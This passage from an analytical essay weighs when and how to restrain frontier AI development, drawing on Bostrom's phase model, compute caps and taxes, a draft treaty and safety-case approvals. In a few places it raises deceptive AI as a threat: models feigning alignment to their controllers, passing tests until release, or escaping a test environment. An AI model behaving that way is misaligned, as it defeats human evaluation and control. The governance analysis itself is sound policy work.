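- The necessary preparation takes so long that only a complete stop allows enough time for it.

A regime can also combine the two approaches. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario called Plan A, in which countries first hold growth to one doubling a year by trading a limited supply of compute permits. They then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts, and can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

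Long restrictions may build up less overhang per year than short ones. Chip makers will hardly change their plans for a six-month pause. But a five-year limit could reduce demand for chips, which would slow hardware improvement because manufacturers learn by producing in volume. felipecalerof is unsure how strong this effect would be. If developers were already short of chips, demand might stay above supply even during a slowdown.

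### Bostrom's phases

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the idea that safety work goes faster at some stages than at others. He divides the future at the point where artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes ready to deploy. He leaves the term undefined, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each phase has its own yearly rate of safety progress:

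- **Phase 1** lasts until AGI is ready. Researchers have only theory and weaker systems to work with, and progress is 5% or 10% a year.
- **Phase 2a** is the first 3.6 months with AGI in hand. Researchers can examine the real system and raise its capabilities slowly while they look for failures. Progress runs at 70% a year.
- **Phase 2b** lasts another year, at 25%. The easiest problems are gone, but researchers still benefit from the real system and from AI assistance.
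- **Phase 2c** lasts five years, at the same 5% or 10% as Phase 1.
- **Phase 2d** continues indefinitely at 2%, with only fundamental problems left.

In less than 16 months, Phases 2a and 2b together remove about 48% of the risk that remains when AGI arrives. Phase 2c then removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, so its five years remove only 23% of the risk left when it began.

Bostrom calculates the best pause after AGI becomes available in eight scenarios, five of which appear below. The columns give the risk of catastrophe if a launch happened today, before any safety work in Phase 1.

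| Phase 1 | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and 5% progress in Phase 2c | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years at 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 5 years at 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 years at 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
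| 20 years at 10% | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same few numbers recur because they are when phases end. Phase 2a ends after 3.6 months, Phase 2b after 1.3 years and Phase 2c after 6.3 years. Progress slows sharply at the end of each, so continuing to wait is often not worthwhile. The pauses in the last row are short because 20 years of steady work have already removed 88% of the original risk.

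These results depend on Bostrom's high death rate, his assumptions about discounting, quality of life and risk aversion, and the rates of safety progress he chose. So the table is better evidence that front-loaded progress favours a short, late pause than that the pause should last 1.3 years.

### The waiting rule with a fast first year

A simpler example separates the effect of timing from Bostrom's other assumptions. Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it at a rate of 50% a year for the first year and 5% a year after that. Under the waiting rule, the acceptable risk at launch, m / (m + k), rises when safety progress (k) slows.

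After the fast year, the risk is about 12.1%. (k is a continuous rate, as in the earlier examples. A single yearly cut of 50% would leave 10%.) With a background risk (m) of 0.75%, the acceptable risk is 1.5% during the fast year and 13% afterwards, so the regime should wait for the whole fast year and then stop waiting. With m at 0.1%, the acceptable risk in the slow period is only 2%, and the risk takes 36 more years to fall to that level.

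| Background risk per year | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome if launched now | After one year | After the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37 years | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| 0.75% | 1 year | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 2.5% | 1 year | 80% | 86% | 86% |

People who care mainly about humanity's long future and people who care only about those now alive both want the first year of delay here, but they disagree about the 36 years after it. With m at 0.1%, the first year raises the chance of a good outcome by almost eight percentage points, more than the next 36 years combined. Even at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the same rule justifies the full fast year, although it justified no delay at a steady 10%.

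The example also shows how much timing matters. A one-year delay while safety progress is only 5% would reduce the risk from 20% to 19%, while a one-year delay at the faster rate would reduce it to 12.1%.

### Speeding up first

If the most productive safety research can't be done until AGI exists, it can make sense to reach AGI sooner and pause there. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes calculations in which the decision-maker can shorten Phase 1, the period before AGI, as well as choose the length of the pause. Suppose that AGI would normally arrive in ten years, safety progress until then is 5% a year and the starting risk is 20%. The best plan is then to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

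Higher risks reduce the benefit of hurrying. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 99%, the best launch date is 8.6 months after AGI would normally have arrived. If Phase 1 lasts five years at 10% progress and the starting risk is 80%, it is best not to speed up at all. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down while scaling it up and deploying it.

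This advice depends heavily on the background risk. Skipping Phase 1 in the first example leaves a risk of about 10.5% at launch. Under the waiting rule, an extra year at 5% progress is worthwhile if the risk at launch would otherwise exceed 33% with Bostrom's death rate, 13% with Carlsmith's death rate for individuals, or 2% with his figure for civilisation. The 10.5% risk is below the first two thresholds, which supports skipping Phase 1, but above the third, which supports keeping it. The case for hurrying is therefore much weaker for anyone who gives great weight to future generations.

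The model also places all the danger from AI at the moment of launch, so keeping a finished AGI in a laboratory for a year adds no AI risk. *Pause For Thought* describes the opposing view that a sufficiently powerful system could endanger humanity from inside a closed test environment. If so, the right time to stop is before such a system exists, which is where felipecalerof puts the critical window. A reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called pausing at the last moment "the Tokyo Drift strategy", comparing it to accelerating towards the edge of a cliff and then pulling the handbrake. An ideal regime can rely on people to stop when required, but even perfect human compliance would not contain an AI that can escape.

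### Do safety researchers need powerful models?

The argument for a late slowdown assumes that researchers learn much more from capable systems than from weak ones. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose used this idea to oppose any pause. According to *Pause For Thought*, she argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. In her view, the theoretical work done before such models existed, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was mistaken and left behind ideas that still mislead the field.

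Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had been right about some things and had described something like the direction of modern alignment research. By the end, the disagreement was mostly about how much credit Bostrom's book deserved. Some of its theory was useful, but most of its guesses about practical methods now look outdated. That supports Belrose's view that experiments matter, but not her claim that the earlier work was worse than nothing.

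Belrose also thought that alignment was going well, since developers had got language models to behave. Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others objected that a model might learn to tell the people who control it pleasant things while keeping different goals. Good behaviour in current models would then be weak evidence of how more powerful ones would act. They did not settle this disagreement, which affects how much researchers can learn from working with models that are closer to being dangerous.

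Even if Belrose is right about experiments, her argument applies mainly to an early freeze. Slowing down later would give researchers better models to study, and limiting only the next generation would let them keep studying the current one. Carlsmith sees research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, as the main purpose of restraint.

Some people object more fundamentally that such research will probably fail. Carlsmith describes a view on which current methods are so unpromising, or so likely to produce new capabilities by accident, that the time should go to something else, such as technologies that make human researchers more capable. On that view, safety progress would not speed up sharply near AGI, and there is no reason to approach it. The case for a late slowdown therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that studying one generation of AI helps people control the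 next.

### The case for starting early

Slowing down just before the danger requires recognizing that it is near. felipecalerof concedes that people may be in a critical window without knowing it. Supporters of a surgical pause also accept this and recommend erring on the side of caution.

In the worked example, with a background risk of 0.75%, a wasted year before the fast stage lowers the chance of a good outcome by about 0.65 percentage points, while missing the fast year altogether lowers it by about seven. If starting a year early removed any risk of missing the fast year, it would be worthwhile whenever that risk was above about 9%. With a background risk of 0.1%, the threshold is around 1%. This supports starting early, but with a mild slowdown, because a full freeze would cut off the evidence that might reveal when the window begins.

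The potential speed of AI progress is another reason to start early. AI systems that do AI research could improve the software of their successors, which would then do the research faster still, a process known as a software intelligence explosion. If progress became twelve times faster, a year's worth would take a month, less time than most governments would need to agree on a response. felipecalerof suggests watching how much AI increases researchers' productivity and what share of compute companies devote to their own AI research. Because central decisions are slow, one option is a limit that takes effect automatically when such measures cross a set threshold.

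Other dangers may grow as AI approaches the window. Carlsmith mentions the rising risk of an engineered pandemic as an argument for pausing earlier. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds swarms of autonomous drones, political instability and war between major powers. When he assumes that the death rate doubles once AGI becomes available, the best pause in the first row of his table falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months at a starting risk of 20%, and from 6.3 to 2.6 years at 80%.

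Rising background risk mainly weakens the case for a long pause once near-AGI systems exist. In the worked example, the full year of fast safety work remains worthwhile unless background risk exceeds about 7% a year. But in Bostrom's scenarios, safety work goes no faster in Phase 2c than in Phase 1, so a regime that plans several years of slower work can schedule them before near-AGI systems exist and get the same reduction in AI risk while pandemics and war are less likely.

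Bostrom warns that if a pause starts too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. A reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that this might have happened after a pause in 2023 but seemed unlikely after one in 2026. Rational decision-makers would not reject a later pause for this reason, so the warning applies mainly to ordinary politics.

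### Building the brakes

Creating the means to stop frontier AI development takes time, so what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes" has to begin well before any slowdown. People can support this work without agreeing that it is time to stop.

Much of the preparation can happen without slowing AI development. felipecalerof wants public bodies to develop the expertise to judge how severe a slowdown should be. Companies could report their test results, how they divide their compute, and how much AI speeds up their own research. Such measures cause little or no delay, so they avoid nearly all of the background risk that counts against a pause. A late slowdown depends on them, because a regime that starts preparing only once the danger is visible may pass through the window before its measures work.

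It is less clear whether governments should also introduce a weak slowdown early. felipecalerof gives an argument for each side. A mild limit is easier to accept politically, and the authorities can tighten or loosen it as evidence arrives. But once a government has the power to slow AI, it may use that power even when another tool would be better. An ideal regime would restrain AI only when doing so is worthwhile, so the second argument would not apply and preparing early would have very little downside.

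## What to restrain and what to leave free

A regime that slows AI development also needs rules on which activities to limit. Carlsmith wants it to stop dangerous development, let safety research continue, allow harmless uses, and let development resume when it is safe. A shutdown of nearly all AI work would achieve only the first of these aims. He accepts that a shutdown could still be worthwhile if further progress were extremely dangerous and a more selective regime were too complicated to set up at first. But he thinks governments are less likely to adopt a regime that allows no harmless uses and has no plan for resuming development.

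### How the aims conflict

A limit that keeps developers from building powerful systems also keeps safety researchers from studying them. It would hamper safety research done by AI even more, because that research requires models good enough to do the work and a lot of compute to run them.

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a language model according to people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. A ban on every method that makes AI more useful would have prohibited it.

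The waiting rule can be used to estimate roughly how much harm an overly broad ban would do. In the worked example with a starting risk of 20%, a blanket ban that halved the pace of safety research to 5% a year would lengthen civilisation's best wait from 30 years to 46 and lower its chance of a good outcome from 96% to 94%. For people alive today, with a background risk of 0.75%, the best chance would fall from 86% to 82%. On these numbers, permitting the research is better unless it adds more than two to four percentage points of risk by advancing capabilities.

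The remaining aims conflict too. A data centre that runs a hospital's diagnostic software may also be able to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild both. That delay would leave plenty of time to stop a country that cheated, but it could also set back a safe restart by years.

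### Five possible targets

**Single training runs** are the usual target. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and officials can measure compute and act before the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors compute limits over tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because tests can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed to halt general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), unless developers could guarantee their safety. It exempted narrow systems such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis. Such a limit causes relatively little disruption, since people can keep using existing models. But it doesn't cover the experiments that lead to better algorithms, or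 the gains that come from giving a finished model more compute to work through each problem.

**Total research compute** includes those experiments, so limiting it would directly slow the search for better algorithms. According to felipecalerof, the final training run uses only about a tenth of a company's research compute, and the rest goes to trials, failed runs and producing training data. The one-tenth figure is weak evidence, since it comes from one company in one year, with some support from the accounts of smaller Chinese firms. A limit on each company would not stop ideas from spreading through publications, and it would hold back only the leaders while others catch up.

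**Algorithmic research** is the hardest of the five to restrict. A ban would cover improvements that need little compute, but it would interfere with universities and start-ups and could easily block safety work. Carlsmith notes that governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he is fairly optimistic that a committed government could enforce a similar law on AI within its own borders. Verifying that other countries comply is much harder.

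**Chip production and data centres** are easy to find, and limiting them would slow every kind of AI work. This breadth is also the main objection to a limit. felipecalerof points out that a moratorium on data centres would affect ordinary services and specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as much as frontier training. A limit would also take effect slowly, because developers could keep using the chips they already own.

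**Deployment**, meaning the use of finished models, is the right target for harms that grow with use, such as unemployment. Limiting it does little about a dangerous model inside a laboratory, though it lowers revenue and so leaves companies less to invest. A common proposal is a flat tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. This would tax a weak model that helps a worker at the same rate as a powerful one that replaces them. felipecalerof proposes taxing more capable models at higher rates, but only if evidence shows that they displace more workers. Measuring capability would be difficult, and if the tax were too high, companies would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

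Falling prices would also weaken a deployment tax. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. At that rate, a tax that doubled the price would offset only four or five months of price cuts.

### Caps and taxes

felipecalerof chooses between caps and taxes according to how harm rises with the activity. If harm jumps suddenly at some level, a cap is better. If it rises smoothly, a tax is better.

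Suppose training runs become catastrophically dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP. A cap below that level keeps every run out of the dangerous range. A tax does so only if officials correctly estimate how much a larger run is worth to a company. If they underestimate this, some company will pay the tax and train a model in the dangerous range.

Suppose the harm is job losses that grow in proportion to AI use. If a tax on AI use is slightly too low, job losses will be slightly higher than intended, which is tolerable. A cap would have to ration AI use, and might block valuable uses while allowing trivial ones. Under a tax, people give up the uses they value least, and the government can spend the revenue on helping those who lose their jobs.

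The authorities can predict the economic cost of a tax better than that of a cap, which might ruin an industry if set too low. A tax also limits the overhang, because companies become willing to pay more as AI improves and so put some of the accumulated progress to use. But for the same reason, a tax slows development less and less unless the authorities keep raising it. And the company willing to pay the most may be the most dangerous, such as one trying to automate AI research.

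Tradable permits fix a total and let companies buy and sell shares of it. They work for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. But a computing operation used for frontier research may be far more dangerous than the same operation at a start-up, so a market could move compute to where it does the most harm. This objection also applies to the permit trading in Plan A.

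### Combining a research cap, a tax and a training cap

To address misalignment, catastrophic misuse and a software intelligence explosion, felipecalerof recommends combining three limits. The first is a hard cap on the compute each company may use for research in a year. The second is a progressive tax below that cap, which exempts small firms and rises as a company approaches the cap. The third is a separate limit on any single training run.

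The limit on single runs is necessary because companies normally use only part of their research compute for the final training run and could otherwise shift the rest into it. In a hypothetical scheme, a company pays no tax on its first 40 units of research compute, pays a rising rate on the next 60, and cannot go above 100. If its final training run normally takes 10 units, it could abandon its other research and put all 100 into one run ten times the usual size. The research cap would slow progress in later years but would not prevent that immediate jump.

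A company could qualify for a higher research cap by getting approval for a safety case showing that it can manage faster growth in capability. This would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

Companies could try to evade the limits by splitting into several firms or by labelling research as inference. Inspectors could check for mislabelling by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the company's total, and a very large training run would be difficult to disguise. Even in an ideal regime with no evasion, companies would have trouble classifying some work, such as using one model to generate training data for another. felipecalerof would count any compute a company controls if the results benefit its research. Under that rule, safety experiments would probably count too, so authorities who wanted more of them would need to exempt them or give them a separate allowance.

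### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a cap that never changes permits more capable systems every year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an actor with 1/N of a frozen leader's compute catches up in

ln N / ln r years.

The 2024 estimate of a halving every eight months makes r about 2.83, which gives Carlsmith's catch-up times of 27 months with a tenth of the compute and 53 months with a hundredth.

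Later work mostly points to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a common scale of capability and finds efficiency gains higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. That is close to what matters for a rival trying to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates 2.1-fold a year by testing individual innovations and extrapolating.

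| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Catch-up with a tenth of the compute | Catch-up with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 37 months | 74 months |
| 2.8-fold | the 2024 estimate | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6-fold | illustrative middle value | 15 months | 31 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 14 months |

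The rate is very uncertain. The Epoch AI review gives an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold a year, which means an actor with a tenth of the compute would catch up in seven to 40 months. The estimates it collects for the main stage of training run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, which correspond to catch-up times of 24 years and five months. The rate is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and models outgrow the benchmarks used to compare them. Some calculations also assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could distort the result severalfold.

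A compute cap may also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to innovations that help more as training gets larger. If that is right, much of the apparent progress came from building bigger models, and a regime that stopped models from getting bigger would stop part of it. A rival with little compute would also benefit less from the same innovations. But the results depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude from experiments that were tiny by frontier standards.

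Better data could help a rival more. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and used 3% of the compute. A leader that is frozen but still sells access to its model may therefore help others catch up.

Even if every developer obeyed a fixed cap on training compute, they would build more capable systems each year as algorithms improved. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall by about 65% a year at the 2024 rate of algorithmic progress, or by 90% if algorithms became ten times more efficient each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could lower the cap whenever a model matches earlier benchmark results with less compute. As the cap falls, it affects more people. PauseAI expects that training a potential superintelligence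 might someday cost only a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, so it proposes considering limits on publishing algorithms and improving chips.

### The strictest detailed scope

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (November 2025) restricts training, chips and research together. Its numerical limits are best guesses that a technical body could revise. The unit for chips is the H100, an Nvidia AI processor.

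| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training | above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| New training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| New training | below 10²² FLOP | free |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Connected or co-located chips | more than the equivalent of 16 H100s | only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban on new training starts slightly below the frontier of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and many were free to download, so the agreement leaves them in use but limits how much further anyone may train them. A developer whose run needs approval must submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree to the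 run in writing.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few private individuals. A cluster that size takes about a week to perform 10²² FLOP but two years to perform 10²⁴. Countries would have 120 days to locate larger clusters and move them into declared facilities, which could be privately owned. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track every one, though the governing council could limit yearly output.

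The research restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. No one could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology even from the 10²⁴ limit.

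Scher and colleagues would restrict research, which they say is normally a bad idea, because more efficient training methods would let small runs catch up with large ones. The compute limit above which they ban training is 100 times the limit below which training needs no approval. At the 2024 rate of progress, a run small enough to need no approval would match today's largest permitted run after 53 months, and 16 chips could complete it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

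Several of the restrictions would be unnecessary if everyone complied. The chip register and the ban on decentralised training exist mainly to expose cheating. The ban on efficient chips is largely for the same purpose, since those chips would make secret data centres easier to hide. Even with full compliance, an ideal regime would still need the training limits and some restriction on general-purpose methods, because progress made within the rules also weakens a cap.

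The agreement leaves less room for safety research than its exemptions suggest. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but they would need official approval to test a new alignment technique in a training run above 10²² FLOP. They would also be working on systems much weaker than the dangerous ones, and if the case for a late slowdown is right, they would learn less from them. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so it is safer to stop early. Once a model can do catastrophic harm or automate AI research simply by running, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments must also control how people use the model. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously that capable, so their reliance on training limits becomes less secure as models improve.

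### Capable tools instead of agents

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would base restrictions on the type of system. As Carlsmith describes it, Aguirre proposed in 2025 to give up AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and to develop "tool AI" instead. AlphaFold, for example, is extremely capable but works on one kind of problem. A self-driving car acts by itself, but only on the road. A chatbot can have broad knowledge without pursuing long projects of its own. Aguirre hopes such tools could provide much of what people want from more dangerous systems.

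The proposal distinguishes between kinds of AI capability rather than stopping or allowing all progress. Carlsmith agrees that there may be many useful systems with narrow skills, short-term goals or little independence. But he expects people to give up more than Aguirre hopes, and he warns supporters of restraint not to play this down. The loss would be greatest for work that needs broad skills, long-term goals and independence together, such as a long research programme across several sciences.

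He also doubts that tool AI could be a permanent solution. A permanent ban would require permanent enforcement, which would be hard to sustain and might itself be dangerous. He therefore sees tool AI as a temporary stage during which safety work continues. The boundary between tools and agents also needs enforcement because a programmer can easily turn a capable chatbot into an agent by adding software that lets it issue commands and respond to the results. Nobody would do this in an ideal regime, so tool AI is more attractive there than in practice.

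### Using the time

How much a regime should leave free depends partly on who is supposed to solve the alignment problem during the delay. Human researchers could begin with existing models, without new frontier systems. But Carlsmith expects that they would need a very long time to solve a hard version of the problem. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt they propose might last for decades.

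Automated alignment research could be much faster than human research, since developers can run many copies of an AI researcher at high speed. To allow it, the regime would have to let developers build AIs capable enough to do the research and use large amounts of compute for inference. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble. The first capable systems may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The AIs would also have to be trustworthy, or controlled tightly enough to do useful work even when it conflicts with their own aims, and people would need good evidence of one or the other. Carlsmith thinks developers have a good enough chance of making these AIs safe to justify the effort.

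In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose making people more intelligent first, because they believe even today's geniuses are not clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research, and AI could speed up only part of this. The enhanced people might also seek power, which is the same kind of danger the delay was meant to prevent.

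Whole brain emulation would create a working copy of a human brain in a computer. This would avoid the slowness of biology, since emulated researchers could run fast and in large numbers. Carlsmith thinks it is still far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort could make a real difference. AI could speed up the work, but experiments on physical brains would remain slow, and he expects capable AI researchers to arrive before emulation does. A regime that relied on emulation would have to allow plenty of AI labour for the research and enough compute to run the emulated brains.

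These options differ in how much they depend on new AI systems. Human research and biological enhancement could begin under a near-total freeze, although enhanced researchers might eventually need to experiment on advanced AI. Automated research would require a looser regime from the start. This is a reason to decide how the time will mainly be used before setting the limits, since a halt strict enough for the slowest option would rule out automated research, which might end the halt soonest.

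People could also use the time to prepare for unemployment, improve how societies make decisions, or work out whether they want superintelligence at all. Carlsmith thinks never building it would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that restraint in practice could last long enough to make that choice possible. An ideal regime would make it possible, so people could decide the question on its merits.

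## Who decides, and on what evidence restraint is lifted

Whatever limits a regime sets, someone has to decide when developers may go beyond them. An approval decision, which Carlsmith calls greenlighting, allows a specified next step of AI development to go ahead.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. It writes a safety case covering what the new model will probably be able to do, the results of tests on the current model, and why the planned safeguards should be enough. It submits the case to a neutral body, whose staff check the evidence and may ask for more. The staff must keep the case confidential because it may contain valuable trade secrets.

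If the evaluators approve, the developer may train this model but needs a new approval for the next one. If they refuse, the developer has to give up the plan. They can also send the application back for more safety work, after which the developer applies again.

Evaluators can use the waiting rule to choose between approving an application and sending it back. Suppose the model carries a 4% risk of catastrophe, and another year of work would lower this to 3%. The year adds a background risk of 0.1% for civilisation, or 0.75% for individuals on Carlsmith's figures, so they should send the application back. A year later, the easiest work is done, and a further year would lower the risk only from 3% to 2.7%. Evaluators who care mainly about humanity's long future should still send it back, but those who count only the people alive now should approve it.

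In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim proposed sorting future models into a banned group, a high-risk group that needs approval, and a low-risk group that developers may release without approval. He argued that a moratorium needs a standing body to make these decisions, because technical change would soon make any fixed policy outdated. He wanted an international regulator with the authority to reject applications for large models.

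Carlsmith proposes that the evaluator not develop AI itself, so that the people who decide which AI systems may exist do not also control them. An evaluator with its own AI project would have a reason to approve it and delay its rivals. Under this separation, companies could also keep competing without merging or sharing their methods. The separation matters less in an ideal regime, where nobody abuses power, than in practice.

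### Many approvals or one pause

Carlsmith prefers repeated decisions to one long pause because he does not assume that researchers will solve the safety problem once and for all. He bases these decisions on the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company states what safeguards it needs before it builds more capable models. He also wants developers to have a realistic way to meet the safety standard for each new level of capability.

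This approach fits the case for a late slowdown, because researchers learn from each generation before anyone builds the next. It also limits the damage from a mistaken approval if evaluators notice the problem before the next step.

But ten approvals that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe add up to a total risk of 9.6%, so evaluators need a stricter standard for each step than for a single launch. Ten reviews that each held up development for six months would also add five years of delay, and with it a background risk of about 0.5% for civilisation and nearly 4% for individuals. A regime with many approvals therefore needs fairly quick reviews, or fewer and larger steps.

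### Testing when nobody knows the risk

The calculations so far assume that decision-makers know how dangerous a launch would be. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers decision-makers who have to learn this from tests. They start out believing that the risk of catastrophe when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later, as in his model with phases.

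In Bostrom's model, researchers test the system again each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20% since the last test. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing. Bostrom ties tests to safety progress instead of the calendar because researchers learn how to examine a system as they make it safer.

Suppose the first test comes after the first 20% cut. A system that started at 20% now has a risk of 16%, so its chance of passing is 84%. Across all seven possibilities, the average chance of passing is 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is the one that started at 20% rises after a pass from one in seven to

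(1/7 × 0.84) / 0.60 = 20%.

The table gives the same calculation for every starting risk.

| Starting risk | Risk at first test | Probability before test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
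| 99% | 79% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

Before the test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24% and a fail raises it to 64%. If the system also passes the second test, the average falls to 13%. If it fails both, the average is still 56% despite the extra safety work.

### Responding to results

With tests available, decision-makers need a policy that specifies whether to launch or wait for every possible set of results, rather than a launch date chosen in advance. Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backwards from the end of the period in steps of about 18 days. In most of his scenarios, the best policy is to launch within a year or two if the system is fairly safe and to wait longer if it is very dangerous.

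A simpler example shows why this does better than a fixed date. Suppose a system's starting risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the background risk is 0.75% a year. Without tests, the best plan is to wait 13.7 years in either case, which gives a good outcome 83.9% of the time. If people could find out the true starting risk, they would launch immediately if it was 5% and after 19.7 years if it was 50%, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 87.6%.

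A single test of the kind in Bostrom's model achieves much less. The best wait is 10.8 years after a pass and 18.8 years after a fail. The overall chance of a good outcome is 84.4%, only half a percentage point higher than with no test. The gains from testing in Bostrom's own results also look small, partly, he says, because his tests are rare and insensitive. At the rates of progress he assumes, only two tests take place in the first 16 months after AGI becomes available. He adds that real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on.

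The tests are good at separating terrible systems from ones that might be acceptable, but poor at telling moderate risks apart. Bostrom gives the example of a 10% and a 20% risk. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a pass is little evidence of which system was tested. If neither risk changed between tests, even ten passes in a row would favour the safer system by only about three to one. Yet under the waiting rule, that difference in risk can mean a seven-year delay when safety progress is 10% a year.

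The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. A dangerous AI that recognised tests and behaved well until its release could pass every time, and evaluators would then learn nothing from its passes. They would need other evidence, such as an understanding of the system's internal workings.

Tests are useful only if the decision-makers act on the results. Bostrom calls this crucial, and an ideal regime guarantees it. Real governments might approve a system after repeated failures because of commercial pressure, or reject it after repeated passes because the public is frightened.

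### Conditions for loosening a limit

An agreement between countries needs to define in advance what would justify loosening its limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this problem for an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the compute used to train an AI. A relaxation condition is a condition in the agreement which, once met, loosens its limits, in this case by raising the cap. Finke proposes four criteria for choosing one:

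- **Accuracy** is how well the condition captures whether the risks have really fallen, even when people with money at stake try to satisfy it without making AI safer.
- **Verifiability** is how clearly everyone can see that someone has met the condition, using evidence that all sides trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is how much freedom each country keeps to act on its own judgement, including by leaving.
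- **Precedent** is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke grades seven types of condition, ranking accuracy as the first criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from it.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
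|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | medium | high | low | medium |
| A fixed time limit | low | high | medium | high |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | low | low | high | medium |
| No AI-related incidents | medium | high | medium | low |
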